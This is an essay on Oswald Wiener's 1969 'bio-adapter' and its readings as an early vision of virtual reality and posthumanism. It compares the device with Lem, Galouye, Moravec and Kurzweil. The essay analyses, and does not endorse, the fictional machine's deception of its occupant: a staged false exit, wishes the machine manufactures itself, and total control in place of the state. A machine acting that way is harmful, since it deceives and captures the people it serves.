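# How Oswald Wiener's bio-adapter has been read as an early vision of posthumanism

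## What is the bio-adapter, and how is it supposed to work?

The bio-adapter is an imaginary machine that the Austrian writer Oswald Wiener (1935–2021) described in an appendix to his 1969 book *die verbesserung von mitteleuropa, roman* (*the improvement of central europe, a novel*). It encloses one person like a suit, shuts out the world and simulates a more agreeable one. Later it takes the body apart and replaces the nervous system, piece by piece, with electronic circuits. Although the description is only a few pages long and the book is difficult, critics, media theorists and curators have repeatedly read the bio-adapter as an early vision of posthumanism.

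Posthumanism has two senses. Technological posthumanism is the expectation that machine minds, including uploaded humans, will succeed biological humanity. Critical posthumanism is a theoretical criticism of the idea that the human being is a self-contained, autonomous subject, and a theorist can hold it without expecting any such machines. Transhumanism is the view that people ought to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Two technologies come up constantly in these debates. Virtual reality is a computer-generated environment that surrounds the senses and responds to what the user does. Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. One proposed method, gradual replacement, exchanges parts of the brain for artificial ones so slowly that the person notices nothing.

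### Wiener and his book

Wiener played jazz trumpet in Vienna and from 1954 belonged to the Vienna Group, a circle of experimental poets with H. C. Artmann, Konrad Bayer, Gerhard Rühm and Friedrich Achleitner. *Zur Theorie eines » roman«* (Cipani, 2022) describes how they assembled texts from pulp fiction, advertising slogans and scraps of grammar books; sometimes they rang strangers from the telephone directory and worked the conversations in. In 1959 Wiener joined the office-machine maker Olivetti, where he built up the data-processing division of the Austrian branch. He stayed until 1966 according to Röller's *Oswald's Hubble*, or 1967 according to Austria-Forum's *Wiener, Oswald*. The job taught him programming, but within a year he hated it, as he told Hans-Christian Dany (2014) in the interview *Oswald Wiener*, and he began to write the book. By then he had stolen a copy of Norbert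 Wiener's *Cybernetics* from an American lending library in Vienna. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication through feedback in machines, organisms and societies. One of its emblematic devices was the homeostat, first built by Ross Ashby, which restores its own stability after every disturbance. Wiener moved to West Berlin in 1969, ran a café-bar, studied mathematics and information science, and from 1992 to 2004 held a professorship in Düsseldorf. In his later research on thinking, he worked with a small group, observing and writing down his own mental images as they formed, and asked how much of the process a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could capture.

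*the improvement of central europe* is a plotless montage of aphorisms, insults, essays and scholarly notes, all in lower case and with Roman page numbers. It includes a fictional theatre evening at which the actors thrash well-known public figures. The foreword alone takes up about a quarter of the text. The book's recurring subject is language, which Wiener treats as an instrument of rule. In his view, words and the state together determine what a person can experience. Central Europe hardly features, and Wiener remarks in the book that he had lost interest in the place but still thought it a fine title. Stanitzek (2017), in *Komma*, insists on keeping the comma before "roman" ("novel") in the title, which librarians and scholars habitually replace with a full stop, as though "roman" were merely a subtitle. According to Höllwerth (2019), in *mein ideal. ich schreibe für die kommenden klugscheisser*,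 Wiener wrote most of the book between 1962 and 1967 and finished it after six weeks in custody. The journal *manuskripte* printed a first version in instalments from 1965 to 1969, and Rowohlt published the expanded book in 1969. Its three printings that year totalled 8,000 copies, which is a lot for a text of this kind.

Wiener writes about the bio-adapter in two places that are easy to confuse. "appendix A", which begins on page CLXXV, describes the machine. "notizen zum konzept des bio-adapters, essay" (notes on the concept of the bio-adapter) is a separate piece on page CXXXIV. Mikuláš (2020), in *Oswald Wieners interdiskursive Produktionspraxis*, keeps the two apart, but Halle für Kunst's *Walter Pichler*, an exhibition text from Graz, gives the title of the notes to the appendix. The notes explain very little about the machine, although Wiener does define it there as an attempt at "desertion"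 from all world-pictures and from history. Most of the essay argues against behaviourism, the school of psychology that describes an organism only by its inputs and outputs, leaving out consciousness. Wiener calls cybernetics the "fulfilment of behaviourism". He also criticises the linguistics of the day, Wittgenstein's philosophy and early attempts at artificial intelligence, including artificial neural networks. The appendix reads almost like a technical prospectus. The following account of the machine is based on it, with Wiener's later remarks added where they help to explain it.

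### The first stage

Wiener opens the appendix by presenting the bio-adapter as, in his opinion, the first sketch worth discussing of a complete solution to all the world's problems. He also calls it the chance of the century, "liberation from philosophy by technology". Schröter (2004) quotes the passage at length in *Das Netz und die Virtuelle Realität*, a history of computer utopias. The machine is meant to replace the world. This is conceivable because Wiener treats the environment as a sender and receiver of vital messages, which include food, entertainment, metabolism and "geistwechsel", a coinage for the mental equivalent of metabolism. On that description, anything that keeps up the exchange is an environment. The natural environment does this badly, is out of date, and has to serve everybody at once. A machine could maintain the exchange better, and for one person only.

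Wiener describes the human being outside the adapter as a "schleimklumpen", or lump of slime, exposed and nervous, shaking with the fear of life and rigid with the fear of death. He counts language, logic and the power of thought as part of its wretched equipment, along with the sense organs and tools.

A person enters the adapter, which sits between the "insufficient cosmos" and the unsatisfied human and seals the person off hermetically from their old surroundings. Its hardware consists of medical-mechanical modules that act on the body and miniature integrated circuits, then a new kind of component. At this point the person's body is whole, their brain is untouched, and they know perfectly well where they are.

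The adapter begins by continuously scanning the person's needs. It also studies their behaviour, which Wiener, who worked in data processing, describes in programming terms. The machine carries out an "analysis of the branchings" and establishes "jump conditions". In programming, a conditional jump makes a program either continue to the next instruction or move to another part of the code, depending on whether some condition holds. Applied to a person, the method produces a map of what they do in different circumstances. The adapter uses this map to "assemble" its own behaviour to fit. ("Assembling" is the programmer's word for turning written instructions into code that a machine can run.) The simulation can therefore adapt to a decision that the person has only just made.

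The adapter also talks to the person inside it. In the first stage, Wiener writes, it stands in for the "outside" by acting as a partner, and the person feels engaged in a game-like dialogue with a well-meaning authority. Decades later Wiener told Dany that he had given the machine the voice of "a benevolent older colleague". It was meant to switch beliefs on and off with words, without acting directly on the nerves. This fits the rest of the book, where people ordinarily use language to gain control of one another's minds, and it explains how the machine can do so much to a person before it acts on any nerve cells.

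Inside the adapter, the person goes on living in familiar surroundings, but better than they ever dreamed. The adapter supplies their favourite partners, dishes, poisons, places and occupations one after another, always holding a little back to keep up the suspense. They succeed at everything they try. They know they are better looking, cleverer, healthier and more desired than before, and they fulfil old wishes, see the world and lead.

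The adapter scans the person's needs only until it can produce needs itself, for the sake of greater pleasure. This change matters more than any of the earlier comforts. At first, wishes arise in the person, and the machine detects and meets them. Once the machine generates the wishes too, the person no longer has an independent part in the exchange. The person still wants things and gets them, but cannot tell the new wants from the old. Wiener presents this as education, in which the adapter's learning structures lead the person "cautiously" through phases of ever wider sensory and intellectual enjoyment, culminating in an expansion of consciousness.

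### The false exit

Someone who knows that they are sitting in the bio-adapter may want to get out, which is a problem for a machine meant to grant every wish. Wiener's solution is to have it grant this wish too.

For stubborn or exceptionally anxious people, Wiener writes, the adapter waits until its information is complete and then stages a resurrection. The person experiences the whole long-winded procedure of climbing out. A committee of the scientists who put them into the machine greets them and may explain that it was all an experiment of the highest importance for state and fatherland. The highest dignitaries honour them, and they go home to a life of leisure on a generous income.

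The person's apparent exit happens entirely inside the adapter. Wiener explains that the illusion could work because the simulated faces and furnishings need only match what the person remembers from entering, which the adapter has had plenty of time to study. If the person remembers little, the adapter can invent the rest.

After the scene, the person is worse off in one respect: they no longer know that they are inside the adapter. They believe they are free, but the comfortable retirement that follows is another wish the machine has fulfilled. If they later became suspicious, they could not check independently, because any evidence would have to come from the adapter.

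### The second stage

By now the body does nothing, and the simulation supplies every sensation that used to come from the limbs, skin and stomach. The adapter starts to dismantle the flesh, slowly enough that the consciousness inside notices nothing. Mikuláš traces how Wiener demotes the occupant in his vocabulary as the procedure advances, from human being to patient, then to the adapter's "content", and finally to a "bio-unit" with a function in its circuits. Wiener also uses the term bio-module for the enclosed person considered as a part of the machine.

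Next, building blocks of "solid logic", a phrase from the computer hardware of the day, gradually replace the cellular circuits of the peripheral nervous system. Wiener specifies that this makes the unit more compact but does not by itself integrate it more closely. Closer integration requires more circuits and a better distribution of information among them. He prefers to speak of constructing more complex and flexible circuits, arranged in hierarchies, than of merely swapping parts. The adapter works especially to preserve sensory quality, the felt character of seeing or tasting something, and it tests extra sensory modules that would allow kinds of sensation no human body has.

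Wiener then describes the same events in two ways. He grants that, in terms of stimuli and reactions, it is accurate enough to say that the adapter's electronics slowly absorb the organisation of the cells. From the bio-module's standpoint, it consists only of consciousness, which undergoes "grandiose" expansions in bursts. The carriers of this consciousness change, he writes, "but imperceptibly slowly".

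That adverb matters because the inside description remains a story of growth only as long as no single exchange is large enough to feel. Wiener's second stage is thus a case of gradual replacement, as defined above, except that nobody asks the person for consent. What is left at the end is hard to name. Höllwerth lists "servo-narziss" among the names for the machine, along with "glücks-anzug" (happiness suit), while Mikuláš quotes the cultural theorist Karin Harrasser, who uses "servo-narziss" for the consciousness that remains. "Servo" comes from control engineering, and "narziss" from Narcissus, the youth in the myth who loves his own reflection. The disagreement may matter little, because by this point the machine and its occupant share one set of circuits.

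### Solipsism, philosophy and the state

Wiener explains in a footnote to the phrase about liberation from philosophy that one of the philosophical problems the bio-adapter removes is solipsism, the position that only one's own mind certainly exists. No experience can settle this old problem, because any experience that might count as evidence for an outside world is still an experience in somebody's mind. The adapter changes the facts without answering this argument, since the world that the enclosed person sees really does exist for them alone and is tailored to their wishes. Schröter sums up the footnote by calling the machine technologically perfected solipsism.

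Strictly speaking, the first stage does not get quite that far, because the adapter exists besides the mind inside it, and a philosopher outside could point to it. The second stage comes closer, since mind and machine now run on the same hardware and the adapter, once the person's partner in conversation, has become what the person is made of. This also clarifies the phrase about philosophy, which means that technology liberates people from such questions by leaving nobody with occasion to ask them.

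The claim about all the world's problems works the same way. Scarcity, rivalry and disappointment depend on a shared world where one person's wishes get in the way of another's. Wiener puts "all" in quotation marks when he writes of the environment that belongs to all. His machine abolishes that common property, and each adapter has its own "individualised task".

Between the false exit and the replacement of the nerve cells, Wiener writes that the adapter now controls the bodily and mental states of its contents in every last detail, and has thereby "taken the place of the state". His earlier notes give some idea of what he thought the state did. In them he writes of a "holy trinity" of language, state and reality, and presents cybernetics as a kind of guardianship that takes charge of people whose responses deviate, presses correct language on them and brings the ratio of input to output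 back to the norm. A state needs interrogations and institutions to do this, whereas the adapter does it all from inside a suit worn by one person, who enjoys it.

### Pichler's helmet and the date of the text

Wiener dedicated appendix A to the artist Walter Pichler, a close friend who regarded himself as a utopian architect. The obvious link between them is Pichler's *TV-Helm* of 1967, also known as the *Portable Living Room*. It is a white polyester shell, 120 centimetres long, with a television monitor inside. The wearer sees only the screen. In *TV-Helm (Tragbares Wohnzimmer)*, the entry in the Generali Foundation's collection, Breitwieser and Wiesener present it as Pichler's response to the call for political art in the late 1960s. They say he thought that criticism should begin with television and telecommunications themselves. They also quote the principle behind the helmet, that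 clothing is the first layer of architecture and the room comes only after. The bio-adapter, a happiness suit that replaces the whole world, is easy to see as the next step.

In the interview, Dany told Wiener that the passage had "emerged in reaction to" an object by Pichler. Wiener said only that Pichler's helmet, which had a small television screen and shielded people from their surroundings, was enough for him to dedicate the bio-adapter to Pichler. He could have added the dedication after finishing the text, so it does not show that the helmet was the source.

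The dates support this narrower version. Schröter dates the first draft of the appendix to 1965/66, a year or more before the helmet. But Pichler's series of *Prototypes*, which includes the helmet, began in 1966 with a viewing device in aluminium and brass, and Wiener may well have seen sketches or heard his friend's plans. He also kept working on the book until 1967, so the helmet could have influenced the version that Rowohlt printed. However, when Dany asked where the idea came from, Wiener named the notion of society as a homeostat and a problem in the theory of knowledge, and did not mention Pichler again. Most likely, Wiener had already described the machine when the helmet appeared, and he recognised in the helmet something he had written.

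## Why do critics and exhibitions see virtual reality and machine enclosure in it?

Reviewers in 1969 and 1970 treated the book as an event in the history of the novel. M. A. Orthofer's 2023 web essay for the complete review, *die verbesserung von mitteleuropa, roman*, quotes three of them. *Der Spiegel* called the book a monstrous torso and a literary perpetual-motion machine that mainly impressed other writers. In the *Times Literary Supplement*, John Neves found that the tension between the scholarly apparatus and the unpredictable leaps held the reader's attention. Rainer Schulte, in *Books Abroad*, ranked it among the most important innovations in the novel since Proust and Joyce, but said it was not about anything in particular. None of the quoted passages mentions the bio-adapter. This suggests that the bio-adapter was not what struck people first, though the quotations are too short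 to prove that the reviewers ignored the appendix. As late as 1980, Hans Wolfschütz, whom Orthofer also quotes, said the book's central theme was the gap between the need to express oneself and the inadequate means of doing so.

Orthofer instead emphasizes that the machine is "singularity-like", a reference to the singularity, a hypothetical moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Orthofer counts this quality of the machine among the parts of the book that still impress.

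According to Schröter, "virtual reality" became a public topic after 1987. He argues that from about 1989, virtual reality and computer networks filled a gap that the end of the Cold War had left in people's utopian hopes. Critics looking for precursors of the new technology could now find one in Wiener's appendix.

### The cyberspace anthology

The Austrian artist and media theorist Peter Weibel was well placed to connect the bio-adapter with virtual reality. In 1990 he edited Wiener's *Probleme künstlicher Intelligenz* (problems of artificial intelligence) and wrote a long essay on virtual reality, *Virtual Worlds*, for Ars Electronica, the festival of art and technology in Linz. Weibel (1990) called virtual space "psychotic space" because it abolishes the border between wish and reality and makes the user feel omnipotent. He took up the computer artist Myron Krueger's definition of artificial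 reality as an environment in which computers register people's needs and respond to them. He also asked whether machines that imitate people ever more closely would eventually make them superfluous. These ideas could all apply to the bio-adapter, but the essay never mentions Wiener. Weibel also concluded that the spectator who steers a virtual world cannot be turned into digital form, whereas Wiener's appendix describes this happening to the occupant in the bio-adapter's second stage.

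Three years later Weibel and the journalist Florian Rötzer reprinted the appendix in their anthology *Cyberspace. Zum medialen Gesamtkunstwerk*. Schröter quotes their one-sentence explanation that Wiener was "already" dealing with cyberspace in the novel the appendix comes from. The editors did not tie this to any particular passage.

Whether they were right depends on what they meant by "cyberspace". Weibel had used the word in his 1990 essay for the psychotic environment just described, and in that sense it suits the first stage very well, since the adapter reads the occupant's wishes and builds a world out of them. But many people use the word for a space created by computer networks where users meet one another. Wiener's machine is nearly the opposite, because its single occupant interacts only with the machine.

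The 1993 reprint also changed the text's context by placing it in a book about new media, whereas readers in 1969 had come to it as an appendix after some 170 pages on language and the state. Not everybody read it as the editors did. A Mediamatic review of Wiener's later work on artificial intelligence called the bio-adapter an "epistemological thought experiment", or one about knowledge. But the reviewer thought that the adapter left the human being with only a brain, and overlooked the last step, in which it replaces the brain as well.

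### Schröter: the user as prisoner

Schröter gives the fullest argument for reading the appendix as a text about virtual reality. He justifies the choice in a footnote by noting that Rötzer and Weibel had reprinted it in their anthology as a matter of course. His reading is therefore not quite independent of theirs, although he supplies the reasons they left out.

He traces the history of the wish for a perfect illusion. He asks why so many writers imagined total simulation around 1965, and he distrusts the habit of tracing the wish back through centuries of painting. Earlier stories had taken the cinema as their model. Aldous Huxley imagined films that the audience can feel (1932), and in *The Invention of Morel* (1940) Adolfo Bioy Casares told of a man who falls in love with a woman who never notices him because she is a recorded projection.

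Schröter sees the break in the flight simulators of the Second World War, which do respond to the pilot. In Ray Bradbury's story "The Veldt" (1950), a nursery produces whatever landscape the children want, including its smells. The children lock their parents inside, where the lions of a simulated savannah kill them. By the early 1960s simulation was spreading through science, medicine and politics. One project used data on types of voter to predict the result of an American presidential election more accurately than any other forecast. Stories about simulated worlds multiplied at the same time, and Schröter places the bio-adapter among them. He calls it perhaps the most extreme description of total immersion, in which an artificial environment completely surrounds a person.

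Schröter cites the programming passage and the machine's conversation with its occupant to show that the adapter is an interactive machine. His main argument is that a perfectly interactive simulation would make its user a prisoner, whereas a flight simulator only controls the person inside it. Someone at the cinema can always test the illusion by looking away or speaking to the actor, because the film carries on regardless. A simulation that responds to everything would also respond appropriately to these tests. If it supplied touch, smell and taste as well, the user would have nothing left to check it against.

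He adds the film theorist Jean-Louis Comolli's point that people enjoy realistic illusions because they know they are being deceived and go along with it anyway, which leaves them a certain freedom. The staged release from the adapter takes away their awareness of being deceived.

Schröter's argument moves from technology to control, and it explains the false exit better than any other reading. It explains less well why people would stay without being tricked. Contented occupants are captive too, but deception has little to do with it. They may know where they are and have no reason to leave, because the machine has learned to produce their wishes as well as satisfy them.

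The second stage fits Schröter's scheme less easily. He describes the body as the first environment of consciousness, so a machine that replaces the world and then the body carries immersion to its end. This joins the two stages elegantly, but Wiener's adapter also replaces the circuits that carry consciousness, and those are hard to describe as an environment. Schröter notes that such ideas lead into the field of the posthuman but doesn't pursue the point. He also declines to decide whether the text is a technocratic utopia or an ironic attack on one.

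Schröter also does not think engineers were working towards such a machine. A simulator that copied flying completely would kill the trainee in a crash. The smell of burning would teach a pilot nothing, and by the time a pilot could smell it, it would be too late anyway. Scientific and military simulations are useful because they leave things out. On his account, the appendix is good evidence of what people around 1965 hoped and feared from simulation, but much weaker evidence of where the technology was going.

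### Was Wiener first?

The word "already" in the anthology raises the question of who had the idea first, which Schröter's comparisons mostly answer. He thinks the idea was circulating at the time, and does not claim that the writers influenced one another.

In *Summa Technologiae*, his 1964 book speculating about future technology, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem asks whether one could create an artificial reality that nobody can tell from the natural one. He calls the technique "phantomatics" and imagines spectacles that break the picture up into as many points as the retina has light-sensitive cells. More important to him is the two-way exchange between machine and person, which makes phantomatics "an art with feedback". Lem concludes that the phantomatised person is the machine's prisoner, and he examines at length what tests of reality might remain. He even considers a "superphantomat"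 to which the inhabitants of a whole planet are connected until they die, while automatic devices keep their bodies going. This idea is very close to Wiener's first stage and predates Wiener's first draft by at least a year. The main difference is that Lem's planet shares one apparatus, while Wiener gives each person their own adapter.

The American novelist Daniel F. Galouye published *Simulacron-3* in the same year. Its hero, Douglas Hall, helps build a simulated community whose inhabitants believe their world is real. The operators use them to predict how actual people will vote and what they will buy. Hall discovers that his own world is also a simulation and serves the same purpose for someone else. Galouye anticipated the life inside an illusion that Wiener's occupant leads after the false exit. But Galouye's simulated people unknowingly work for pollsters and advertisers. Wiener's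 adapter has no such client and runs for the benefit of the person inside, which makes it more benign and harder to object to. Galouye also lets Hall escape into the real world.

For the replacement of the body, Schröter points to Herbert W. Franke, an Austrian physicist who wrote science fiction. Franke's novel *Der Orchideenkäfig* (*The Orchid Cage*, 1961) ends with what Schröter regards as a similar scenario, and he names the film *The Matrix* as a later case. He makes the comparison only in a footnote and does not say how close the similarity is.

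Wiener's more original ideas, at least compared with the works that Schröter discusses, are a machine that goes from meeting needs to creating them, and the replacement of nerves by circuits as a technical procedure, told from the standpoint of a consciousness that notices only its own growth. He did not invent the artificial world that is indistinguishable from the real one, the user as its prisoner, or the person who does not know that the world is simulated.

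### The English versions

An English version appeared in 2001 in *The Best of Austrian Science Fiction* (Ariadne Press), edited by Franz Rottensteiner and translated by Todd C. Hanlin. The publisher explains that science fiction has no deep tradition in Austria and that its authors are sometimes professional scientists; Franke and two other contributors are physicists. The online catalogue Worlds Without End lists "The Bio-Adapter" last in the volume and labels it a short story, which is odd for a text with no plot or named characters. The anthology grouped Wiener with Franke, as Schröter's comparison would, and presented the machine as a fictional invention. A reader who knows only this version would not learn that Wiener had made it an appendix to a book about language.

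The 2019 edition instead presents the appendix as a book in its own right and as a work of media theory. Beate Geissler and Oliver Sann edited it for the Berlin publisher Kadmos, with a translation by Geoffrey Winthrop-Young, an introduction by the media theorist Siegfried Zielinski and an afterword by Röller. In the afterword, Röller says little about virtual reality and focuses on Wiener's lifelong question of whether a machine could do what goes on inside a mind, and on Wiener's method of watching his own thoughts.

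Daniel Irrgang, who introduced the afterword when the journal *Interface Critique* published it, calls the machine a "perfect interface". In his account, it is meant to make an increasingly complex world bearable by adapting the wearer to the world's oddities. Over time the boundary between wearer and adapter disappears, and the adapter takes control. Irrgang follows Wiener closely on this takeover, but he reverses Wiener's idea of what the adapter is for. Wiener's adapter shuts out the outside world and builds another one to suit the person. Irrgang's version would describe a smartphone or a navigation system better than it describes the happiness suit, but it does bring out the loss of control, which the word "cyberspace" obscures.

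Nathaniel McBride made a third translation, which the complete review mentions while complaining that readers outside the German-speaking countries still underrate the text. McBride also translated the interview in which the bio-adapter is treated as a forecast of the internet.

### Dany: social networks and Google Glass

The artist and writer Hans-Christian Dany, who had published a book on cybernetics and the "control society" the year before, visited Wiener for the magazine *Spike* in 2014. He told Wiener that the bio-adapter "very precisely" predicted structures that emerged half a century later through social networks or with Google Glass, spectacles with a small built-in display. Dany thought they shared a closed system in which people see only reflections of their own desires. Later in the conversation, he added that communication systems make it ever easier to turn people into controllable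 objects.

The first claim, about technology, is the weaker one. Google Glass lays information over a world that the wearer still sees and moves through, while the adapter seals its occupant off. Pichler's helmet is much closer to the adapter. Social networks consist of other people, with the envy and quarrelling that Wiener's machine is meant to remove. The comparison does fit the passage in which the adapter scans a person's needs until it can generate them. A service that records what its users look at and then decides what to show them next on that basis does a modest version of this. "Very precisely" is still too strong, because Wiener describes the principle in only a sentence or two and doesn't mention networks, advertising or companies.

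Dany's claim about control has firmer support in the text, since Wiener writes that the adapter has taken the place of the state, but Dany does not ask who does the controlling. The operator of a social network collects information about its users for its own purposes. In the appendix, scientists load a person into the machine, and after that no outside party appears to benefit from what the machine learns. The adapter controls its occupant completely, but for the occupant's pleasure. Dany's reading therefore links Wiener's machine to a political situation closer to the one in *Simulacron-3*. The second stage also plays no part in this reading, because users of social networks keep their bodies, and if they are only gazing at their own reflections, it makes no difference what their nerves are made of.

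### Graz, 2026

Both concerns came back in an exhibition on Wiener at the Halle für Kunst in Graz, which ran from 20 May to 6 September 2026. Sandro Droschl curated it with Franca Zitta, and two scholars of Wiener's work, Thomas Eder and Thomas Raab, advised on behalf of his estate. It showed older artists close to Wiener, such as Günter Brus, VALIE EXPORT and Pichler, alongside younger ones such as Josh Kline and Tishan Hsu. It included a large photograph of Pichler's television helmet.

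Halle für Kunst's exhibition text *A.rtificial I.ntrospection O* (2026) hardly mentions virtual reality. It describes the "partly ironic" bio-adapter as part of a radical criticism of the humanist idea of the subject. The curators write that the human being in the appendix is an automaton, not an autonomous conscious entity, and that it dissolves into its environment, which takes the form of "a technical suit of gratification". This reading is in the spirit of critical posthumanism and doesn't depend on the existence of head-mounted displays. The curators then connect it with the present, in which algorithms help to make decisions in administration, law and the military, and language models imitate human conversation. They worry about control and ask whether observing one's own thinking might be the last form of agency left.

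Wiener's increasingly degrading names for the occupant support the curators' reading well, as does the programming passage. But the curators' word "automaton" fits the occupant only as an engineer outside would describe them, and Wiener also tells the story from the bio-module's standpoint. In that account, the body and independence dissolve, and only the inner life survives. The same exhibition text praises Wiener for objecting that Alan Turing's test, which judges a machine by its answers in conversation, ignores subjective consciousness. He is unlikely to have forgotten that objection when he designed the adapter.

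In August, during the exhibition, Dany returned to the machine in a lecture, *Oswald Wiener’s reflections on the tension between dandyism, paranoia, and AI*. According to the announcement, he now sees two ways to understand the bio-adapter. In the older one, it is a seductive helmet that softens its wearer's consciousness with personalised pleasures and finally absorbs it. He calls this a kind of vampirism, which is close to what he had told Wiener in 2014. The newer reading starts from a fault in artificial intelligence. When developers train each generation of a model on the output of earlier ones, without enough fresh material from people, the results lose quality or variety. Researchers call this Model Autophagy Disorder, or the Habsburg effect, after the dynasty's inbreeding. Dany finds the same exhaustion under the helmet, where desires feed on themselves until they reach heat death,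 the physicists' term for a state in which no energy is available to do anything.

Dany had already used this image in the 2014 interview, when he said that society as a whole, stabilised by cybernetics and afraid of anything new, was drifting towards a kind of heat death. In the lecture he applied the idea to the machine instead, turning a complaint about social control into a technical diagnosis.

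The diagnosis has some support in the appendix, since an adapter that fulfils needs it creates resembles a model that learns from its own output. But Wiener describes the result as growth and gives no sign that the pleasures become stale. Dany may well be right that they would, because a sealed machine with a single occupant seems unlikely to find anything new for long. This is a good objection to Wiener's design, but Dany presents it as something Wiener foresaw.

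## How close is it to mind uploading in Moravec, Kurzweil and later fiction?

The bio-adapter's second stage, in which circuits replace nerves, matters little to readers who approach it from virtual reality. It is more naturally compared to mind uploading. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, names two methods, gradual replacement and scanning the brain to load it into a computer. Both appear in the work of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, whom Krüger (2019), in *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit*, regards as the founder of technological posthumanism. Schröter goes no further than the word "posthuman", so the parallels between Wiener's procedure and Moravec's have to come from their own texts rather than from a critic.

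### Moravec's operations

Moravec (1989) describes the most famous procedure, a surgical operation, in *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988). The patient is awake, and only the skull is numb. A robot surgeon lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain, measures the top few millimetres and writes a program that behaves like the tissue. A screen shows where the program's signals differ from the tissue's, and the surgeon corrects the differences. The patient can then hold down a button that makes electrodes override the tissue and feed the program's output to the rest of the brain. "You should experience no difference," Moravec writes. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the idle cells and goes a fraction of a millimetre deeper. By the end the skull is empty. The old body dies in spasms, and after a moment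 of darkness the patient opens their eyes in a new one, whose style, colour and material they have chosen.

*Mind Children* also contains a gentler method. Seyringer (2014) quotes it in *Post-zerebrale Utopien*, an essay on the brain utopias of the 1990s, and Moravec (1986) had already explained it in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. It uses the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. When surgeons cut this bundle to treat epilepsy, their patients seemed almost unaffected, and only subtle tests revealed a deficit. A patient who read the word "brush" could pick out a brush at once with the right hand, while the left hand wandered from object to object. Moravec concluded that each half can work alone and communicates with the other only when a task requires it, which makes the bundle a good place to monitor their communication.

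Moravec would cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres, and connect both ends to a computer. At first the computer only passes signals on and monitors them. It uses them to build a model of the person's mental activity, and later adds messages of its own that give the person new knowledge and abilities. As the brain deteriorates with age, the computer takes over the failing functions, until the brain dies and the mind is entirely in the computer. Moravec hoped that a helmet or headband might one day do the same without surgery. *Souls in Silicon* (Pohl and Moravec, 1993) retells the procedure as a story in which the patient tries to think about the family in the waiting room while technicians slide a fine comb into the bundle.

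Of Moravec's methods, this one is most like the bio-adapter in how the machine gains influence over the person. Wiener's adapter scans needs until it can produce them, and Moravec's computer monitors thoughts until it can contribute to them. In either case, the person would have trouble telling which needs or thoughts came from the machine. The two are less alike after that, because Moravec's computer leaves the brain to die of natural causes, whereas Wiener's adapter takes it apart.

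Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) comes closest to Wiener's order of events. It begins with a harness that controls everything the wearer senses and measures everything they do. The harness connects them either to a distant robot, whose body they seem to inhabit, or to a simulated body in a simulated place. Both become better than life at home, where the real body is ageing. Eventually people connect their nerves directly to the electronics and discard the harness. They also discard most of their bodies, including their sense organs and muscles, leaving a "brain in a vat" on life support. When its grey matter starts to fail, electronic equivalents replace it bit by bit. As in Wiener's appendix, a suit that simulates a better world makes first the body and then the brain superfluous.

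Moravec also shares one of Wiener's worries. He thinks an uploaded human mind needs at least the illusion of a body, because people in a sensory deprivation tank begin to hallucinate after twelve hours. Wiener similarly takes care that his adapter preserves sensory quality. But Moravec thinks the illusion will eventually take up too much memory and computing time, which uploaded people and artificial intelligences in his cyberspace must work to obtain. A human with a simulated body is as clumsy there as a person in a diving suit among dolphins. To keep up, people replace their innermost mental processes with programs bought from competitors, until the mind that remains is in no sense human. The bio-adapter has no competitors, and it uses its capacity for new kinds of sensation.

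### Kurzweil's additions

The inventor and entrepreneur Ray Kurzweil moved to the centre of the debate later, with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Krüger recalls that nobody he spoke to at a transhumanist congress in London in 2000 had heard of Kurzweil, whose writings Krüger considered less original than Moravec's.

In that book Kurzweil discusses uploading by scanning the brain, but he expects most people to change more gradually. Robots the size of blood cells enter the brain through its capillaries and work alongside the neurons. The artificial part of a person's thinking then grows until the biological part is insignificant. The same robots can also replace signals from the senses with those of a virtual world until the person wants to return to the real one. Kurzweil thus uses one technology for both of Wiener's stages, but his robots begin by adding to the brain, and the person can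 leave the simulation.

### Who decides, and what for

Moravec's patient in the operating theatre approves every layer and could refuse the next one, whereas the occupant of the bio-adapter has no such choice. The contrast is less sharp in Moravec's other versions. The computer in the corpus callosum selects what to add to its owner's thoughts, and the inhabitants of his 1992 cyberspace consent under economic pressure, because those who cannot pay for their memory and computing time shrink and disappear.

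The pace differs too. The robot surgeon finishes in a single operation, the callosum computer takes the rest of a lifetime, and the pace of Kurzweil's robots depends on the progress of technology. Wiener's adapter can work at any speed, as long as the occupant does not feel it.

The largest difference is that Wiener's machine cuts its occupant off from other people and the rest of the universe. After the second stage, the occupant cannot act on anything outside. Moravec and Kurzweil both want to get people further into the universe. Moravec's uploaded minds travel to neutron stars, merge their memories with those of friends and strangers, and finally spread out from the sun with all other life in the solar system. Kurzweil also expects people to meet and work together in virtual worlds.

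This follows from the purpose of each change. Moravec finds it an "annoying certainty" that intelligent machines will overtake us, and in *After Life* he dreads a long life spent listening to them describe their discoveries in baby talk. He sees uploading as a way to keep up with them. Kurzweil wants to overcome the limits of biology, including death. Wiener's adapter promises pleasure and an expansion of consciousness to someone who has withdrawn from all competition, so superior intelligence would bring the occupant no advantage over anyone.

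### If nobody notices

Wiener and Moravec both assume that a mind survives if whatever carries it changes without the mind noticing. Wiener's carriers of consciousness change too slowly to feel, and Moravec's patient never loses the train of thought. Both also speak of the body with some contempt. Under Moravec's theory of "pattern identity", a person is the pattern and process going on in head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". Wiener similarly describes the body as a lump of slime.

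The opposing view, which Moravec calls "body identity", is that a person is their particular body. On that view, the operation kills the patient and leaves behind an impostor who sincerely believes they are the patient.

The button tests whether the program is accurate, but the patient's report cannot show whether consciousness is being lost a layer at a time. If the program copies a layer of the brain perfectly, the rest of the brain receives exactly the signals it would have received from the original. The patient will therefore press the button and report no difference, whatever has happened to the experience that depended on that layer.

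By the end, only the finished program can report on the procedure, and it remembers being the patient and noticing nothing. A duplicate made by a scanner would have the same memories and be just as confident that it was the patient, even if the patient were still sitting in the next room, so the program's confidence doesn't prove that it is the patient. The smallness of the steps doesn't prove it either, because small changes can add up to a large one, as they do when a child grows too slowly for the parents to notice from day to day.

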